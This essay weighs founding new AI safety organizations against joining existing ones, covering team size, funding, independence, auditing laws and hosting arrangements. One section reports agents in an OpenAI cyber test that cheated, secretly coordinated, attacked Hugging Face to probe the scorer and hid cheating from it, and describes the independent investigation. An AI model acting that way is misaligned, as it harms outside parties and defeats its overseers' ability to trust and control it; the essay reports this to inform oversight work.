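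Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argued in 2024 that disruption scores fall automatically as reference lists grow longer. Holst and colleagues found the same year that papers whose references are missing from a database automatically get the highest score. Both criticisms were mainly about claims that science has become less disruptive over time, but either problem could also distort comparisons between small and large teams. A disruptive paper also isn't necessarily a better one. Large teams wrote more of the highly cited papers that developed existing ideas, and a safety technique may need years of that kind of development before anyone can rely on it.

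Even if the finding is right, it concerns the number of authors on a paper, not the number of employees in an organization. Three researchers at a university with thousands of staff are a small team, while a six-person organization that writes a paper with 20 outside collaborators is part of a large one. The study therefore supports small projects, which a large employer can also run. Akcigit and Goldschlag's 2023 study of inventors is more relevant because it compares young firms with established ones, but it measures how much inventors produce, not how unusual their ideas are.

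### Whether researchers with their own ideas can combine

A widely discussed claim in the field is that the best alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Each skilled newcomer with a vision tends to push in a new direction. The usual examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's most influential thinkers, whose research programmes gain nothing from each other. The person who made the claim had tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

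If this is right, merging such people would save little research time, and separate organizations are a smaller loss to the field than the earlier overhead figures suggest. The 60-person team in the table would also never get much better than a six-person one. The claim applies only to people with their own agendas, though. Engineers, research assistants and managers can still speed up one of those agendas.

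Other researchers disagreed about the cause. One thought it was mostly the nature of the problem and partly the field's culture, in which people enjoy inventing their own formal methods more than using other people's. Universities discourage this habit because journals expect authors to build on published work. Another pointed out that no complex project speeds up in proportion to its staff, and that good researchers should expect to fail at coordinating people several times before they learn how. On either view, better managers and different incentives could lead researchers to work together at least somewhat more.

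A third group saw the lack of stacking as an advantage while nobody knows which direction is right. One member had simulated many risky bets with a few very large payoffs, and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of bets. The same person accepted that if every bet needs several years to pay off, running more of them at once does not make any of them finish sooner.

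Gooen accepts that independent teams are useful but doesn't think each one needs its own organization. Many companies give their research divisions a lot of autonomy. He had also heard that Focused Research Organizations, which the non-profit Convergent Research creates to pursue single scientific goals, work as projects inside a larger body that handles their legal and operational needs. He thinks that having to create an organization for each idea can restrict someone who has many ideas.

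He sees one good reason for funders to back many small organizations, which is to find out which ones deserve to grow. To do this properly, funders would have to announce the plan, encourage successful groups to expand and quickly stop funding the others. He didn't think they were doing that in 2023.

His own career also shows where his proposal can fail. He began the work that became QURI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and liked much about it, but left largely because the university was a poor place for programming projects. A large organization can protect an unusual team only if its rules suit the team's work. Before founding, someone with an unusual agenda should ask possible hosts whether they would let the team choose its own projects, hire its own people and keep its funding if the host's priorities changed.

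## Is a new organization more independent and faster?

Founders mean more by independence than freedom from a host's rules. An AI safety organization may also need a frontier AI company's permission to examine its models, a funder's grants or a customer's fees, and each of these parties can influence what it studies, what it publishes and whom it criticizes. A founder no longer answers to an employer's managers but may rely heavily on one funder or customer.

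### Independence from frontier AI companies

A frontier AI company has the most control over its staff. It chooses their projects, can keep their findings confidential, and may fire them for criticizing it in public. Habryka, commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued without giving examples that the flow of safety researchers into these companies has pressured huge numbers of people to understate the risks of AI.

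An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will protect some of these employees. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will bar companies from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. It probably won't protect an employee who simply thinks the company should slow down.

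An incident in July 2026 showed what outsiders can add. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into software by exploiting particular flaws. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

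OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The table shows the terms.

| Part of the investigation | Terms |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or cooperation, and whether the test itself contributed |
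| Excluded | Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Access | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, conversations with nine researchers |
| No access | OpenAI's data systems, and the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
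| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information; the investigators could describe the terms |

OpenAI published its own report the same day as the outside investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report 91. OpenAI's researchers knew the systems better, but the outside investigators had no employer to protect when they checked the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 from a simple search for agents using the message board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well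 over 95% of the board's activity.

Outside checks are especially useful when the result favors the company. For example, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Few readers would have believed the second finding if it had come only from OpenAI.

OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. The dates it chose excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators changed some of their emphasis and tone after its feedback. OpenAI also removed some important material, such as details of how it had trained the main model, though the investigators marked where it had done so. They had to let GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, and because copies of that model had joined the attack,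 they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

One reader of the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted companies to offer the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has in American transport accident investigations, and wanted the law to force them to after serious incidents if they refused. METR also wants deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

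The investigators were also free to give their own opinions. In the same week, one of them published a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that described the attack as "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. An OpenAI employee who wrote that would have been commenting on an employer whose investigation was barely finished.

But none of this required a new organization. METR had been independent for almost three years, and a company under public pressure is unlikely to choose an unknown group. Someone who wants to investigate AI companies from outside can join METR.

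### What joining a company offers

Someone on OpenAI's safety team can follow leads that the outside investigators had to drop. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why agents on the message board acted on each other's requests, but the agreement didn't cover investigating it. An employee might be able to test the idea by training models differently, and then help change how the company trains its next model, a change outsiders can only recommend.

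Computing power is another advantage. The investigators used $400,000 worth of free model access in six days, more than the $300,000 that Hobbhahn suggested for one person's entire first year at a new organization. A small group paying for the same analysis itself would have had to give up a researcher. But OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't query the main model behind the attack either.

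The value of this access depends on whether safety work inside companies makes later models safer. Habryka thinks it has made almost no difference. He thinks Kimi K2, a Chinese model, would be about as likely to be safe as Anthropic's models if developers scaled both up to superintelligence. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work has some value and that he would like more people to prepare for its most dangerous future models. Neither offered a measurement. An applicant who shares Habryka's view has little reason to accept a company's restrictions in return for access to its computers.

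### New work for outside auditors

Governments are starting to require outside checks on AI developers, and this work could fund new organizations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise AI companies, write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Both parties supported it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

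Audits begin in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Failing to arrange an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

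The law will probably create little work by itself, because few companies meet both conditions. If eight did, and each audit took four people half a year, the audits would need 16 full-time staff, about half as many as METR has. Large accounting firms may compete for some of that work. The audits are also narrower than what METR and Redwood did, since a company could pass by perfectly following a weak plan.

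A group founded in early 2027 would have about a year to prepare. Morrison Foerster advises developers to identify possible auditors before 2028, and Levi and colleagues suggest trial audits, so some demand may come sooner. Both firms sell legal advice to the companies that would need it. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, and a federal law could override the Illinois one before the first audit. A founder should therefore have other work planned.

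California has begun by setting rules for AI auditors, in two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 describes "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency has recognized for their expertise.

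According to another California Assembly analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits required by another state law. If the signed version kept that limit, the registry won't create demand for audits by itself. MLex (2026) expects more rules to follow because policymakers increasingly don't want AI companies to assess their own safety. McNerney, the state senator behind SB 813, says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do the job.

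Frontier AI companies have made promises too. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Before accepting such an arrangement, an evaluator should ask who can end it and whether the company can block publication. A company that can withdraw access after a critical report has nearly as much control over an evaluator as over an employee.

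### Independence from funders

Most organizations that refuse company money depend on grants. Funders rarely edit papers, but they decide which topics to fund and can decline to renew a grant after unwelcome criticism.

The usual worry is dependence on Coefficient Giving, which Zurek estimates supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, though Zurek gives no data. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that promising projects may struggle because the foundation's need to protect its public position keeps it from funding some broad groups of projects, but doesn't list these groups. Jake Mendel, who works at the foundation, writes instead that when it isn't doing something people want, there is a good chance that nobody there has had time to think about it. A rejected founder should try to find out which explanation applies, because a second application could succeed if the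 first reached an overworked grantmaker, but not if the foundation avoids the subject.

Funders can also limit an organization's growth. Kidd says AI safety grantmakers have done this to new organizations, sometimes deliberately, though he accepts that it can be right in some cases.

A founder can estimate how much one funder matters:

months before cuts = reserves ÷ (monthly spending × that funder's share of income)

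A group that spends $100,000 a month, takes in the same amount, and has $300,000 in reserve would run out of money in three months if its only funder left. It would last five months after losing a funder that supplied 60% of its income, and a year after losing one that supplied 25%. Gooen says funders take 2 to 6 months to answer an application, so the group can safely criticize a funder only if that funder supplies a fairly small part of its income.

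Gifts from Anthropic's founders and employees, which could exceed everything the field now receives, would make it easier for organizations to manage without Coefficient Giving. But they would create a new problem for organizations that evaluate Anthropic. One critic argues that the company's employees share colleagues, information and a financial interest in its success. Even if nobody at the company applies pressure, their separate donations may therefore favor groups whose work suits Anthropic over groups that want governments to restrict or stop AI development. The critic compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its medicines, which is a conflict of interest even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

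The critic predicts this but documents no case of it happening. Some employees may donate to Anthropic's opponents, and governments and other foundations may provide enough money to dilute the effect. The critic suggests checking after five years whether Anthropic shares supply more than 40% of non-profit AI safety funding, and whether groups that call for binding limits have grown more slowly than the rest.

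The Illinois law bars financial interests between a developer and its auditor, but neither Levi and colleagues nor Morrison Foerster discusses whether gifts from a developer's employees would count. A founder who hopes to audit Anthropic would be safer refusing gifts from its employees until the question is settled. The founder should also get legal advice about any shares they still hold in a former employer. METR has a narrower rule. It takes no payment from a company for an independent assessment, although it accepted model credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face case.

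### Independence from customers

Selling products or services can free an organization from relying on grants, but customers then decide which ones survive. Their contracts may also keep results secret, and the organization may hesitate to criticize its largest customer. Auditors have this problem too. In Illinois, a company cannot pay more for a favorable audit, but it hires its own auditor and may be able to find a more lenient one the next year.

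Customers can also change an organization's purpose. Habryka warns about young founders who end up selling simulated training tasks to AI companies. These tasks score a model's attempts automatically, so the model can improve by trial and error. People who can test models for safety have many of the skills needed to build such tasks, and frontier AI companies will pay for tasks that make their models more capable, whether or not the models become safer.

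The rate of this drift should be measured among businesses, because charities that sell nothing can't drift in this way. Kidd counted two companies that had drifted (Mechanize and Calaveras) against about 150 safety organizations, or 1.3%. If only 20 of the 150 were businesses, the share would be 2 out of 22, or 9%. Kidd was also sure there were other start-ups that harm safety.

Habryka thinks the underlying problem is that markets don't reward safety. An ordinary founder can tell from profit whether customers like a product, but profit is a poor guide to whether the product reduces the risk of catastrophe. Founders therefore need their own understanding of the problem to judge their work. Kidd is more hopeful about business. He lists several venture-backed AI security start-ups, including Theorem and Virtue AI, and advises founders to approach investors once they have a plausible way to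 earn revenue.

An organization's choice of customers may matter more to its independence than whether it is a charity or a company. A business that sells security tools to banks can criticize OpenAI without losing much income, unlike one whose only customers are three frontier AI companies. Before taking a first contract, a founder could ask whether the organization would still publish a finding that embarrassed the buyer, and get a written guarantee of its right to do so.

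### Whether small organizations move faster

A former researcher at Rethink Priorities gives the best account of how size slows an organization. As the organization grew, the researcher felt less free to publish rough or controversial ideas, because a mistake could damage its reputation. Reports on unpromising subjects took longer than they deserved because colleagues examined every claim. The researcher never published some preliminary findings because preparing them would have taken too long. It was also hard to say that wild animal welfare wasn't a promising cause, since Rethink Priorities had funding to work on it.

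Wildeford, who ran Rethink Priorities, prefers larger organizations but agreed that they are much more risk-averse. He said small ones need fewer sign-offs and can take bolder risks, which he considered both good and bad. An organizer at AI Safety Camp claimed that a network of people who can start projects without asking a boss gets far more done than a centralized body. The organizer thought teams of three to seven were often ideal but said the view came from experience and was hard to argue for.

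Waiting for money can cancel this advantage. Suppose a study takes three months. A founder waits four months for a first grant and then spends a week checking each study before publishing it. An employee at an established organization starts immediately, but colleagues take six weeks to approve each study. If neither starts a new study until the previous one is published, the founder publishes a fourth study after 17 months and the employee after 18. A month spent renewing the grant would erase the founder's lead.

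If both start the next study while the last one is under review, the employee's fourth study comes out after 13.5 months and the founder's after about 16, and the founder never catches up. Sign-offs that only delay publication therefore slow research less than they seem to. They do much more harm when they keep work from being published at all, as happened to some of the Rethink Priorities findings.

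The first wait for funding can range from Tsimerman's 12 days to six months, the top of Gooen's range. Job applicants may also wait months for an offer. The AI Safety Camp organizer would like funders to give people with a good record three-year grants to continue their work, which would remove most later waits.

Small organizations that already have money can be very quick. METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August. A founder without funding might not have heard back about a first grant in those four weeks.

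### Which work needs independence

Independence from frontier AI companies is essential for campaigning for laws they oppose, and for work that is useful only if outsiders believe it, such as investigating incidents, auditing the companies and publishing evaluations of their models. A company's safety team is therefore unsuitable for this work, but people can still choose from existing non-profits. Founding a new organization makes sense if those non-profits have financial ties that it can avoid, or if they refuse to take up a question because of their funders.

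For improving how companies train and monitor their models, access usually matters more than independence, and a company job is the more direct route. Much interpretability research depends less on access, because outsiders can study models that developers have released in full, though they need a company's cooperation to look inside unreleased ones. Theoretical research such as agent foundations needs neither company access nor much computing power. It mainly needs patient funding, which a founder has to find and an employee may already have.

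Independence from funders matters most to advocates and to anyone whose findings might embarrass a donor. A group that plans to criticize Anthropic, for example, should secure its first year of funding from other sources before it starts hiring.

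## Is there an option between founding and joining?

Several arrangements let a person lead a new project without founding an organization. They differ mainly in who employs the staff, who raises the money and who can close the project. The table shows the usual pattern, though contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | Who raises the money | Who can close the project |
|---|---|---|---|
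| Trial group of two to five people | Nobody; members live on grants or contracts | The members | The members, or funders who decline to renew |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | The project's leader | The leader or the sponsor |
| New team inside a non-profit | The non-profit | The team's leader, with the non-profit's help | The non-profit's directors |
| Division that tests new teams | The larger organization | The larger organization | Its managers, who can give the staff other work |
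| Merger of existing bodies | The merged organization | Its leaders | Its leaders |

### Trial groups

The six-month trial that Hobbhahn recommends requires little more than a grant and an agreement about when to stop. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he prefers teams to lone researchers and calls independent research a "band-aid" for a much bigger problem. Using his starter-package rates, the trial would cost from $100,000 for two people at the low rate to $750,000 for five people at the high rate.

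Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, began in a similar way. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus started as a planned six-month project with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving added $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced a merger with Resolution, the alignment organization that then received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant.

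Manifund calculates that Timaeus's 2023 donors would have made 53 times their money if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. The result measures later fundraising, which may be a poor measure of the research's value. Manifund also chose one of its own successes after the fact, and a fair average would include groups that disbanded.

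A trial group avoids registration, a board and most paperwork, but its members still have to raise the money. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. If funders take 2 to 6 months to answer, as Gooen says, a group with six months of money must apply again between its first day and the end of its fourth month to avoid a gap in pay. By then it may have few results to show. Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants of 9 to 18 months give a group more time to produce results before it reapplies.

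Choosing a project can also use up much of the trial. *How we spent our first two weeks as an independent AI safety* describes a small group that concluded it had probably kept too many ideas open for too long and run too few experiments to choose between them. An individual can do some of this searching before recruiting anyone. *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things* describes how the founder of Formation Research worked alongside Adam Jones, who led BlueDot's alignment course, until they had narrowed the options to one subject. BlueDot then offered a small grant.

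Members also get no employee benefits. In one job advertisement, Timaeus offered contractors about 30% more than the equivalent salary because they would get no health insurance or paid leave. The extra pay may be enough for a recent graduate, but someone with children or a mortgage may prefer an arrangement with an employer.

### Projects under a fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor can be the project's employer, so the project doesn't need its own legal entity. *Doom Debates*, a podcast about AI risk, has this arrangement with Manifund, which lets American donors deduct their gifts. The host, Shapira, still has to find the donors, and he interrupts the episode *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* to ask for money.

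Sponsors often charge a percentage of a project's income. Whether this is cheaper than doing the administration alone depends on the project's size:

break-even income = yearly administration cost saved ÷ fee rate

Suppose a sponsor charges 10% of a project's income and saves it from hiring an $80,000-a-year administrator. The fee equals that salary when income reaches $80,000 ÷ 0.10 = $800,000 a year, enough for eight people at Hobbhahn's low cost per person and fewer than three at his high one. At 5%, the break-even income would be $1.6 million. A percentage fee therefore suits a small project, and a growing one should ask for a lower rate.

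Places with sponsors are limited. Gooen moved his two-person organization under Rethink Priorities and called the result "a solid win", but he said his host could accept few others. He also found that sponsorship provides only some of what a full organization does. For example, most sponsors don't promise to pay a project's staff if its grants run out. One commenter in the wider debate pointed out that a sponsor making that promise would take on much more risk and would probably accept fewer projects.

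The AI Safety Camp organizer who favored small, self-directed teams wanted more sponsorship because it would let fewer legal bodies serve more projects. The organizer opposed concentrating authority over people in the same way.

A sponsor can also close. Effective Ventures began winding down after FTX collapsed, and one of its projects, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had to set up its own legal entities and run its own operations. CEA welcomed the change because its own operations staff could tailor their work to its needs. A three-person project would find this much harder.

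### A new team at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, the London non-profit whose paid hiring test was described earlier, shows what a host can do for a new research team. Co-director Joe Hardie told Gaspar in an interview that Arcadia first worked with university students and later turned towards professionals and AI safety. It already ran LASR Labs, a training programme, when it started an alignment team. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* records a grant of about £1.26 million for that programme, an office and several community projects.

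*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes how Arcadia's alignment team started. Arcadia had already worked with the UK AI Security Institute through LASR Labs and another programme. It applied to the institute's Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, proposing to hire researchers who would work with the institute's own alignment team. Arcadia brought in Andrew Draganov, then a participant in LASR Labs, to help with the application, and his role grew until he was leading the research. Once the institute approved the funding, Arcadia started hiring and asked Coefficient Giving to pay for additional computing.

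UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round and funded 60. Independent teams could apply on the same terms as universities and charities, so Arcadia didn't need its legal status to be eligible. Its existing relationship with the institute probably helped more, because Arcadia could point to people who had already worked with the institute's researchers. An unknown team with the same proposal would have had to show that it could work with them.

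A host also helps with cash flow. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional circumstances. If eight people cost £60,000 a month and each payment arrives a month after the work it covers, the employer will have spent £120,000 before it receives anything. An established charity may have reserves to cover that, but a new one probably won't.

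By June 2026, after about four months of building, the team had eight people and three projects:

- The first tries to explain what motivates a model, partly by writing documents that predict all its behaviour from examples of it. The researchers are also publishing an analysis of how alignment training can go wrong.
- Another project tests AI debate and then tries to apply it to alignment questions without clear answers.
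- The team is also building software that carries out parts of alignment research automatically.

Draganov thinks the hiring went very well. The paid proposal and references were the most informative steps, and he thinks Arcadia could have judged research ability about as well from those two alone. In the proposal, applicants identified a gap in current research and explained how they would address it and spread the results. Arcadia graded the proposals without seeing applicants' names. The interviews mainly helped it judge whether applicants would get on with the team.

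He was less sure how to network, because he often couldn't tell which conversations would be worth the time. But he found funders' suggestions useful, since funders talk to many senior people and pass on a version of what they hear. He also advises applicants to get at least a written reference from a senior person and not to scale down their request in advance. One reader suggested an easier option, giving the funder a list of people who have heard the plan and what each thought of it.

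Erin Robertson, Arcadia's other co-director, planned the team's culture before anyone arrived, drawing on several years of running LASR Labs. She declined to say whether it had worked, because the team had only just started.

Even with a host, Draganov was both research lead and programme manager. In June Arcadia advertised for a programme manager at $101,600, to take over hiring, team operations and light research management, and a communications and operations associate at $63,500, whose work would include grant reports. With both hired, two of the team's ten people would be support staff. The invented rule used earlier gives a separate organization of ten about 1.8 administrators, so hosting may have saved less staff time than a founder would hope, although some of the work in the two jobs is research support.

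The people who ran this project described it a few months in, when its research was too new to judge. Few readers could copy it exactly. Arcadia hired seven researchers at once, which Draganov and Robertson call highly unusual, and the UK AI Security Institute both funded it and worked with it on research.

The arrangement also had several ties that an independent founder might avoid. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth. Robertson worked part-time at Coefficient Giving, which the team had asked for money, and was due to move there full-time at the end of June. That same month, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and several members of its alignment team started Resolution. Within weeks of its launch, Arcadia's team was losing one of the people who had set it up and some of the researchers it expected to work with.

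### A division that tests teams

Gooen wants large organizations to offer this kind of start routinely. He proposes "Labs Divisions" or "Startup Studios" in place of incubators that encourage people to register a new organization immediately. A new team would get operational help and advice while it tried different ideas and combinations of people. If the project failed, the host could move its best people to other work. If the project succeeded and had strong reasons to be independent, it could leave the host.

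Those reasons include legal risk, reputational risk, and important donors who dislike the host. Gooen also thinks a group that evaluates other organizations should often be separate, as METR now is.

Such a division relieves a founder of more responsibilities than a sponsor does, because the host pays the team, supervises it and raises the money. But the host needs spare managers before the first team arrives, and Gooen says building that capacity can take a lot of time and money. AI safety organizations say they lack managers, so few could start a division soon. Gooen accepts that a founder often has no choice but to create a new organization, and sees that as a weakness of the field more than a mistake by the founder.

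### Mergers

Two existing organizations can also merge. Gooen thinks non-profits do this too rarely. Some leaders lose power in a merger, and charities, unlike companies, can't easily compensate them with large payouts.

Resolution, which launched as Sequent, avoided much of that problem by giving leaders of both groups a place in the new organization. It brought together Timaeus and researchers from the UK institute's alignment team. Timaeus studies how training shapes a model, which might show when to intervene. The institute's researchers study how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, which might show what behaviour to train towards. The founders expected each group's partial success to fill gaps in the other's work. Separate organizations that shared ideas only every six months would do so about six times if superintelligence arrived in three years.

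The merged organization could also spread the cost of security across all its research. Its founders thought AI companies might refuse to share their best models with outsiders who lacked strong security. They also expected that one large organization could more easily raise the $100 million to $150 million they initially wanted.

They were right about the money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, with another $52 million if hiring succeeds and Resolution needs enough computing. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July, a month after the launch. But merging hadn't removed the need for a senior person to run operations. By August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had nearly 30 staff and was looking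 for a chief operating officer.

The merger may also make it harder for other organizations to hire. Sequent's founders acknowledged that experienced people who could start teams were already scarce, and that hiring them might worsen the shortage. They didn't plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring, so the merger will create few places for newcomers unless it pays other groups to do so. The base grant includes a small budget for funding other groups.

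A smaller merger in 2025 began with the closure of Effective Ventures, which hosted both EA Funds and CEA. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) explains that the two projects chose to leave as one organization. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, therefore didn't have to set up on its own. In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA lists the merger among its preparations for finding a wider range of funding for effective altruism.

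Some small organizations end up inside a frontier AI company. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which helps businesses find security weaknesses in AI systems, for an undisclosed price and build its technology into OpenAI's platform for AI agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* says Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and was reportedly worth $86 million. Promptfoo was a security business, not an AI safety non-profit, but the sale is a warning to founders who take venture capital to stay independent. Investors eventually want to sell, and the most likely buyer of a firm that tests AI models may be a company that makes them.

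### What a guest gives up

A hosted team shares its host's reputation as well as its administration. Rethink Priorities' staff became more careful about publishing as the organization grew, and a hosted team has even less say than the host's own staff over how much caution is reasonable.

Reputation can cause trouble in the other direction too. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he and four other researchers were joining Resolution to continue theoretical work once done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which they hoped to speed up with AI. He had worried that Resolution's plan to automate alignment research might also make AI more capable, though his best guess was that Resolution would avoid research that did so. He also wrote that by joining, the team was not endorsing everything else Resolution did, a disclaimer it wouldn't have needed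 as a separate organization.

Larger organizations also make it harder to learn from donations. Suppose one organization runs *m* activities and another runs *n*, and a donor who ranks all of them gives to the first organization. One commenter in the debate over small organizations assumed that the donor must prefer at least one of the first organization's activities to at least one of the second's. The number of possible rankings that fit the gift is then:

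rankings consistent with the gift = (m + n)! − m! × n!

When a donor gives to one of two organizations that each run one activity, the gift reveals which activity the donor prefers. If each organization runs two activities, the gift reveals very little, because it rules out only the 4 of 24 possible rankings that put both of the other organization's activities first. The donor can make the preference clear by earmarking the money, which is easier when a hosted team has its own budget.

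For some groups, these restrictions eventually outweigh the help. When the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) became a separate non-profit, it said the new structure was more flexible and would let it do more to train and support newcomers. A team that expects to become independent should agree with its host at the start on who would keep the grants, staff contracts and name if it left.

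## How can a founder estimate counterfactual impact?

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes an action and what would have happened otherwise. Counting all the work a new team would do overstates its benefit, because some of that work would have happened anyway and the staff would have done something else. To compare founding with joining, a person can estimate the counterfactual impact of each against the same baseline, a world in which they do no AI safety work.

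### What joining is worth

Someone who takes a job usually takes the place of another candidate. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours based some of its early advice on this idea, which it called replaceability. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the post otherwise, so the first surgeon's real impact is fewer than 100 lives saved.

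The other candidate also goes on to do something. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that taking a job releases the next-best candidate for a different one, where she may be the best applicant. The value of joining therefore has three parts:

value of joining = own output in the post − next-best hire's output in the post + what that hire now does elsewhere

Suppose an experienced person would produce 2 units of work a year in a post at an existing organization, where one unit is a typical researcher's annual output, and the next-best candidate would produce 1.5 in the same post. If the experienced person takes it, the other candidate finds less suitable work and produces 0.5. Joining therefore adds 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 unit a year, half of what the person appears to contribute.

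The result depends heavily on what the next-best candidate does instead. Joining is worth only 0.5 if they leave the field, but the full 2 if they find an equally good post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

These quantities are hard to know. 80,000 Hours has apologized for sometimes oversimplifying replaceability, and it worries that it discouraged people from taking jobs at high-impact organizations, including its own. An employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, and the best applicant may be much better than the next. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

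Small differences in skill can also have large effects. In one example from *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a fundraiser raises $1 million where the next-best candidate would have raised $800,000. In another, a new donor gives $1 million after talking to a skilled fundraiser, but might have given nothing with a weaker one.

Employers seem to place a high value on getting their first-choice candidate. In a 2024 survey of people who coordinate effective altruism, respondents said they would typically need tens of thousands of dollars to accept the next-best candidate in place of a junior hire. The survey was small, the question was difficult, and respondents may overestimate how much better their chosen candidates are.

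Senior management posts are the hardest to fill, according to two employer surveys cited in 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026), so senior managers are probably the least replaceable. If a post would otherwise stay empty, the person in the example contributes 2 − 0 + 0 = 2.0 by joining. But many employers promote junior staff when they can't find experienced outsiders, so an applicant shouldn't assume that the post would stay empty.

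### What founding is worth

A new organization's output is also partly a transfer from elsewhere. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* argues that hiring people who already want to do good only helps to the extent that they do more good in the new job than they would have done in another. A founder therefore has to subtract the work that the recruits would have done:

value of founding = (1 − chance that someone else founds something similar) × (expected output − recruits' output elsewhere)

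Suppose the person in the example recruits four people, and that nobody else would have founded anything similar. The organization has a 30% chance of succeeding and producing 5 units a year, and a 70% chance of struggling and producing 1. Its expected output, including the founder's own work, is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 units a year. The four recruits would have produced 0.3 each elsewhere, or 1.2 in total, so founding is worth 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.0, the same as joining.

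If there were a 25% chance that someone else would have founded a similar organization, the value would fall to 0.75. This assumes that the other founder would have been just as good and hired similar people. It also leaves out anything useful the other founder does instead, which would raise the value.

A founder can estimate how likely someone else is to start a similar organization by asking funders and incubators what other proposals they have seen. 80,000 Hours' *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* warns that other people have often taken the most obvious ideas. Finding a great idea that no one has taken usually requires an advantage over others who are looking, such as expertise, a new discovery or unusual motivation.

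### Whether failure costs little

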